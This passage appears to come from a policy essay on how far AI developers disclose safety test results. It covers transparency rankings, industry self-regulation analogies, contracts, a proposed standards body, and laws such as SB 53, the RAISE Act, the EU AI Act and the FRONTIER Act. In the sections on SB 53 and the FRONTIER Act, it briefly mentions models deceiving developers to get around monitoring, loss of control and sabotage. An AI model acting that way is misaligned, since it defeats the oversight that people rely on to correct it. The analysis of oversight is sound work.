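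The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, publishing scores may lift the companies at the bottom without making the leaders much more open. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because their customers ask more questions before they buy.

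The index is a rough guide to safety disclosure, since many of its indicators cover other topics, such as training data and energy use. It also isn't fully independent of the White House study, because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both and based the method of one on the other. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

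The leaders scored higher on sharing information than overall. Anthropic got a B+ for it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. No company got more than a D+ for preparing for the extreme risks of future AI. A company can therefore be fairly open about practices that the graders consider inadequate.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some, including Anthropic, now make a pause depend on what competitors do. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. A company that openly withdraws a promise hasn't broken it, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. But governments can't rely for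 long on promises that companies can withdraw when they become difficult to keep.

The grades depend on how much weight the experts chose to give each indicator, and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful because it can't verify companies' claims. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that hides nothing could lose marks on the second because it disagrees with the institute.

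Rankings also change with what the graders look at. Stelling and colleagues, who read only the frameworks, put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. They note that AI Lab Watch, another ranking, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also considered things like safety research and model cards. None of these scores directly measures how safely a company behaves. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026 may eventually provide better evidence about those two companies.

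### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers could study conduct much more directly in the American chemical industry. After the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, the industry feared that the public and legislators would turn against it. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care program in the late 1980s. Members had to commit to codes of practice for areas such as pollution and plant safety, but at first the program had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

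King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical companies in a self-regulation program with those outside it, using data on about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their pollution, relative to the level expected of similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

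Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, with data up to 2001, found mixed effects. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds.

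A plausible explanation is that an accident destroys a company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may follow a voluntary code where it helps them avoid their own losses and neglect it where it mainly protects outsiders. If so, we would expect AI companies to keep promises to protect their model weights from theft more faithfully than promises to publish bad test results. The White House scores can't settle this, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security.

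In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cover earlier years, so they show how the program worked without certification but not how much certification helped. Members also chose to join, so they may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

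A federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, so researchers could find out that the program was disappointing on pollution without relying on what its members published about themselves. No law makes every AI developer report the same safety measurements, so if the signatories of the Seoul commitments took no more care than other developers, outsiders might not be able to tell.

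### Clinical trials and the medical journals

Medicine had a problem very similar to selective reporting in AI. Drug companies and researchers could run several trials of a treatment and publish only the encouraging ones. Public registers of trials existed, but many researchers ignored them.

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its member journals would consider a new trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began after July 1, 2005, and researchers had until September 13 of that year to register trials already under way.

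*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of trials on the main American register rose by 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Other pressures had been building, including a lawsuit over hidden trials of an antidepressant, but the timing suggests that the editors' deadline caused much of the rise.

Acting together helped the journals enforce the rule. If one journal alone had refused unregistered trials, researchers could have sent their work to a rival, and the journal would have lost good papers. The penalty also required no court or inspector, because an editor only had to check for a registration number and reject any paper without one.

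Many researchers still registered their trials poorly or not at all, and many journals published them anyway. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials published in 2008 in leading journals, some of which hadn't signed up to the rule. Only 46% of the trials had been registered, with a clear main outcome, before they ended, and 28% hadn't been registered at all. In 31% of the properly registered trials, the main outcome in the published article differed from the one on the register. Some of these changes may have been innocent, but readers couldn't have noticed them without the register.

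In 2007, Congress required many clinical trials to be registered and to report results, usually within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. Regulators could fine those responsible up to $10,000 a day. Even so, *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that only 13% of the trials probably covered by the law had reported results on time, and 38% had reported them at all. Some of the delays may have been legal, because sponsors could postpone reporting on products that regulators hadn't yet approved.

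The government published clearer rules, which took effect in January 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had done so on time and 64% eventually. The two studies counted different sets of trials, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Regulators had still not fined anyone. They sent their first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

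The journals' modest penalty seems to have changed behavior faster than the much larger fines, probably because researchers expected the journals to enforce it. But the two rules required different things. Registering a trial takes a few hours at the start, before the researchers know whether the results will be favorable. Reporting results takes more work, and by then a sponsor may have something to hide. AI companies are likely to show the same pattern, being more willing to list the tests they plan to run than to publish results that make a model look dangerous.

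Registration would also be harder to define for AI. A clinical trial has a first patient, a main outcome and an end date, but a developer may run the same test dozens of times on successive versions of a model, so a rule would have to specify which runs count. Developers also don't need an editor's approval to release a model, so a refusal like the journals' would have to come from someone whose business or cooperation they can't easily do without.

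## Binding companies through contracts and a standards body

AI developers don't answer to anything like the medical journals, so without a new law they would have to choose to give someone power over them. They could sign contracts that let others sue them, or join a standards body that can punish its members. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for neither.

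### The White House Accord

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their agreement with President Trump fills two pages, including the signatures. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems by themselves.
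- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Under this arrangement, the directors learn of bad results, but the published accounts of the Accord describe no requirement that a company tell the public its test results or the auditor's findings. A company could receive a damning audit, show it only to the board committee and still meet the third layer's requirements.

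The Accord also leaves the auditor's terms to the company, so METR's broad right to publish at Anthropic and Apollo Research's narrower right at OpenAI might both qualify. On common standards, the signatories agreed only to meet regularly and develop them. They also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". To enforce it as a contract in an American court, someone would normally have to show that the companies meant to be legally bound, made reasonably definite promises and got something in return. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the document is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and sets no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories have since agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, which makes a breach easier to notice, but they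 have announced no penalty for missing the date.

A company that falsely claimed to follow the Accord might be accused of deceiving its customers. But its duty to live up to that claim would come from consumer law, and the company could avoid that duty by claiming less.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already run their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, and both published their findings on August 27. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

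Both companies published unflattering results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but got more answers wrong. These comparisons are rough because neither company could test a rival's model as expertly as its own.

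By publishing on the same day, the companies avoided the main risk in a stag hunt, in this case that one would disclose and the other wouldn't. But the exercise covered only models that were already on sale, and neither company had promised to repeat it. The companies' access to each other's models was also insecure. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude, though it said access for safety testing would continue.

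In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, which could have made the exercise permanent. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would get access to the other's commercial models through the interface that customers use, look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behavior, and keep none of the other's data. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that summarised the same report, said that unreleased models were excluded.

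Accounts of what happened next differ. Rai described the negotiations as continuing, but Wallstreetcn dates the lawyers' discussions to earlier in the year, and the headline of The Information's original story, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests the companies did not reach a deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a podcast's summary that they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract stage. That is a weak source, but neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement since.

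Ehsan suggests two reasons the lawyers might have hesitated. A tester learns where a rival's safeguards fail, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. These objections are weaker for this deal than for one covering unreleased models, because any paying customer could already do much of the same.

Liability is a more serious obstacle. Elon Musk, who has proposed that companies test one another's models before release, said a company that ignored a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability if something went wrong. Injured people could use the warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger. This gives companies good reason to avoid being tested, but it also lets a test influence a release even if the contract sets no penalty. Ehsan argues that companies are unlikely to accept this risk voluntarily, because the first to do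 so creates evidence against itself while its rivals don't.

The reported terms would have filled few of the gaps in disclosure even if the companies had signed. The accounts mention no duty to publish test results, and testing that starts after a dangerous model is released is too late to delay its release.

### What a contract could enforce

Even a stronger contract might not deter a company from hiding a failed safety test. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers promise one another to publish every failed test within 30 days. One of them hides a failure and launches its model on time, which earns it $200 million. American courts usually award the loss that a breach caused the other party, and the four rivals might struggle to prove that they lost even $5 million. Most of the people endangered by the hidden failure never signed the contract, so they probably could not sue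 under it.

The companies could agree in advance on damages of $300 million, which would make hiding the failure unprofitable if the others were sure to find out. But courts generally treat an agreed sum far larger than any reasonable estimate of the loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, so raising the damages to deter concealment also makes them less likely to be enforced.

A court order to publish would be more useful. Judges can order a company to keep its promise when money would not make up for breaking it, and the four rivals could reasonably argue that no payment replaces a missing safety result. The rivals would first have to learn that the result existed, so the contract would need to give an auditor access to each company's testing records.

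Someone must also be willing to sue to enforce the contract. A company that had left information out of its own disclosures might not sue for fear of a counterclaim, and all five companies could agree to cancel the contract if it became inconvenient. They could reduce both problems by giving a nonprofit the right to enforce the contract and by promising to announce any change several months before it took effect. Contracts can therefore bind companies to disclose only if they are willing to be bound and to give an outsider real power.

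### A regulator like the stockbrokers'

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He suggested that industry should provide most of the funding, since the organisation would need expensive experts and computing power. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

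FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires almost any firm that trades shares or bonds for the American public to join it. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and it can bar individuals from the industry. An expelled firm can no longer legally do most of its business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, and finally to a federal court.

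The government also supervises FINRA itself. The SEC must approve most of its rules and can overturn its punishments. Expulsion is FINRA's heaviest sanction, but in 2024, 17 years after FINRA was formed, a federal appeals court ruled that it probably couldn't expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

An AI standards body without government backing could expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its models. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects similarly to Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank supervisors, who can influence banks only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

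### The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began holding working-group meetings on a standards body in July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). That was before Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on an idea from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

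The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, Stan reports. Sam Altman said the leading labs had to create a body even without government support, and the three companies went ahead with plans for their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. According to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper relaying The Information's reporting, the body would also turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable criteria. This could fix the vagueness that made the White House and Seoul promises hard to assess. The companies had not decided whether the body would also test models itself. They had approached former White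 House officials Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar about running it.

The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, none of the three appears to have announced a launch. On December 2, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA-style body among the ideas under discussion.

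Stan notes that the companies have not specified the standards body's enforcement powers. They could copy some of FINRA's powers by contract. For example, the contract could require each member to deposit money that it would lose for a breach, although a very large deposit might meet the same objection as excessive damages. The body could also publish its findings or withdraw a company's certificate.

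A certificate would matter more if other businesses required it. Insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet an approved standard, and hospitals, banks or cloud providers could likewise refuse to deal with an uncertified developer. This would be the closest equivalent to the medical journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials. Without a law, it would work only if enough of these businesses thought the certificate was worth requiring, and they might not if AI companies had weakened the disclosure rule to reach agreement.

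### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act also limits what rivals can agree to, because it prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

Antitrust law usually permits companies to agree to disclose information. In 1925, the Supreme Court allowed makers of maple flooring to pool statistics about their costs and past sales, because they did so openly and had not agreed on prices. Publishing safety results in a common format seems even less likely to harm competition, since customers can use the results to choose between products. Privately exchanging plans for future models would be riskier, because rivals could use them to avoid competing. Belfield wants companies to disclose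 several such plans before training, including start dates and computing power. Companies would be safer giving these to a government than to one another.

Shared safety standards can also be lawful. In The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp describes a case in which a court upheld an organisation's manufacturing standards for commercial refrigerators. A company challenging such standards had to show that the organisation had discriminated against it, or that the conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Hovenkamp thinks a properly run standards organisation is a promising way to manage AI risks, because legislation is slow and must satisfy too many interest groups.

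He is much more doubtful about a bare agreement to limit innovation. He argues that companies competing for profit can't be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation for society and would probably choose much less. One case he cites began in 1969, when the Justice Department accused America's big carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial.

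An AI company could answer that a joint limit would protect the public, whereas the carmakers' alleged agreement kept a safety improvement off the road. American courts have been unsympathetic to such arguments. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. Hovenkamp allows that a serious enough threat might change the courts' position.

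Pachocki's proposal for shared limits on capability would test this. He wants companies to stop at an agreed level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, until they make measurable progress in understanding and monitoring their models. Al Bayan reports that he also wants transparency standards that would let people compare companies' results. The transparency standards could probably survive without the limit, and are much easier to defend legally. (Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores aren't comparable unless companies use the same data, so a limit would need common reporting anyway.)

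A joint rule on monitorability might fall between a product standard and a ban on innovation. Requiring a test of whether monitors catch sabotage would resemble the refrigerator standard, while banning a whole class of powerful designs would give a court more reason to suspect the companies of avoiding competition.

Amodei's September proposal included a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse".

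Companies have a reason to want legal certainty. Private parties can sue them under the antitrust laws and win three times their losses, so a friendly administration can't fully protect them. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favorable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. These risks are a good argument for clear guidance on common reporting, but a weaker one for an exemption, because companies can already do most of what a disclosure agreement requires. An exemption would matter mainly for joint limits on development, where the danger to competition is also greatest.

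### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar complaint about the law that Amodei proposed on November 30. As quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, he called the plan "regulatory capture" and argued that big labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. A $5 million audit would take 5% of annual revenue at a company that earns $100 million a year, but only 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. Sacks also pointed out that a big lab may have a single family of models to test, while other businesses produce many small custom models.

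Companies have captured standards bodies before. In the 1980s, America's National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Hovenkamp describes another case in which members of an engineering society used false statements to get it to reject a competitor's boiler part. The Supreme Court ruled against the companies behind the steel vote and against the engineering society, so competition law offers some protection. But a rejected company may lose years of sales before it wins in court.

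Supporters of common rules can answer the complaint about cost by exempting small developers, as Anthropic's 2025 proposal did. Disclosure also costs less than auditing, as STREAM's short template suggests. A standards body could charge fees in proportion to revenue, let any developer apply for certification, and give most of the votes to people who don't work for its members.

But Axios notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting small companies will leave some of these models uncovered, though including those companies will strengthen Sacks's objection. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover a dangerous model from a small company, but the company would have to pay for some testing to find out whether the rules applied.

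Rules can also suit large companies by being too weak. AI Central argues that the Accord's signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so they promised little new. It adds that they would benefit if lawmakers later imposed the same structure on competitors who would have to build it from nothing. A standard would be better evidence of good faith if it made the companies that wrote it publish something they now withhold, such as sample questions or full details of elicitation.

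### Companies that don't join

Only six companies signed the Accord, and only three are planning the standards body. Cohere, Mistral and DeepSeek belong to neither group. If the members' rules are burdensome, a developer that stays out gains an advantage, and members may then relax the rules or leave.

This matters less for disclosure because members can easily report the basic facts about their tests. If a non-member publishes its models for download, evaluators can also test them without its cooperation, although the files alone won't show what tests the developer ran or how it uses its internal models. A small group can therefore start a common reporting standard, and customers can press other developers to adopt it.

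A small group would find it much harder to sustain a rule that delayed releases or limited what its members built. Each delay would give outsiders time to catch up, and the members couldn't make them wait. In September, Amodei had urged companies to coordinate, but in his November essay he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

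## Binding companies by law

A law applies even to developers that would never join a standards body, and they can't opt out of it. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. They differ in how much the public learns. Congress was considering a bill that could override the state laws.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on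 "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The law doesn't set thresholds itself. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company that removed specific thresholds, as xAI did between its draft and final frameworks in 2025, would now have to give a reason.

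Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer needs to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition would have made it much harder for Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, although Google might have argued that an experimental release counted as evaluation. A company does not have to publish a report on a model it shelves or uses only internally.

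The law requires much less detail than STREAM. The developer in the earlier example could report that its model scored 62% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, against a threshold of 65%, without mentioning the human baseline or the margin of error. It would take a bigger legal risk if it also didn't mention the 12 questions that the model refused to answer. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A court might have to decide whether the omission was misleading.

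Companies can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a company had hidden an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but from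 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal risk assessments public.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it under the law.

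The law doesn't require anyone outside a company to check the company's reports. It protects safety employees who take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not those who take the same concerns to an evaluator such as METR. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million each.

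### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended the following March, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended law closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and similar duties to publish a framework and a report on each new model. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

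The bill that New York's legislature first passed set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, and would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California had also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, and in both states the negotiations weakened the penalties more than the duty to disclose.

Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill before Congress, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute on frontier safety.

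### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules have no minimum revenue and apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. They began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

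SB 53 lets companies decide in their frameworks how they will assess risk. The AI Act directly requires them to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also record the results and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The only document the Act itself requires them to publish about a model is a summary of its training data, which need not mention safety tests.

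A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time of release. In the report, the company explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and when that reasoning would fail. It also includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests. The three public reports that Reed and colleagues graded lacked similar details, so European officials should be getting some of the information that readers most needed.

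The company must also use independent outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find a qualified evaluator. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The public is entitled to much less. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Under these rules, the developer with the 62% score might have to show the AI Office its method, its refusals and a sample of its model's answers, while the public might see only one sentence.

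European law can therefore require a company to disclose its safety results to the AI Office but not to the public. This may still make people safer, because the Office can demand more information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. But outsiders can't tell whether officials are reading the reports carefully, and independent researchers can't point out mistakes that officials miss.

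### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. As introduced, it would cover the same models as SB 53 but divide developers into three tiers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

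The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all covered developers to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, and federal officials would set its minimum contents. Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the public would see a redacted audit report. The company could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

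Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, which could access their unredacted records at any time. This organisation would judge whether the company's protections were good enough, while the auditor would check only whether the company had kept its own promises. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the development or use of the model.

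The bill also fills two gaps in SB 53. It includes help with cyber weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company would have to consider people who use its model for hacking as well as models that attack on their own. It would also make any loss of control a reportable incident, even if nobody got hurt.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
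|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Models presumed to have systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger companies |
| What the public sees | Framework; summary of risk assessments with each new model | Much the same as California | Summary of training data; safety summaries if necessary | Framework, model reports and redacted audits |
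| What only officials see | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Incident reports and risks from internal use |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Much the same as California | In public summaries, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Similar to California, plus methods of preventing risk |
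| Who checks | Attorney general can sue | State office and attorney general | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Outside auditors; licensed verifiers for the biggest companies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
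| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Framework and audit duties at least a year after enactment |

### Efforts to override the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Under this override of state law, called preemption, a company would have one set of rules to follow, but if federal officials wrote weak rules or didn't enforce them, the states couldn't make up for it.

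Trahan has since changed her mind about the override. On November 19, she released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. The new version would also add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

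Under a federal floor, someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but a state law with a shorter deadline and a narrower definition of an incident would be harder to compare with the federal law.

The bill had made little progress by early December. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. No report of the hearing seems to have appeared. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out that divided government makes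 the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, the president signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The Federal Trade Commission has since sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. They have not repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

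Political pressure can still stop a bill before it becomes law. In February 2026, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

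### When a penalty deters

Suppose a company gains G by hiding a bad test result, pays a fine F if it is caught, and expects to be caught with probability p. The expected fine is p × F, so the company is deterred only if p × F is greater than G.

In the contract example from the previous section, a developer gained $200 million by hiding a failed test and launching on time. Assume it has $50 billion in annual revenue, hides the test for 180 days, and has a 25% chance of being caught. The table shows the most it could pay for a single violation, with the FRONTIER Act's penalty accumulating daily.

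| Law | Maximum fine | Average cost at a 25% chance | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $750,000 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $180 million | $45 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $375 million | More than about 13% |

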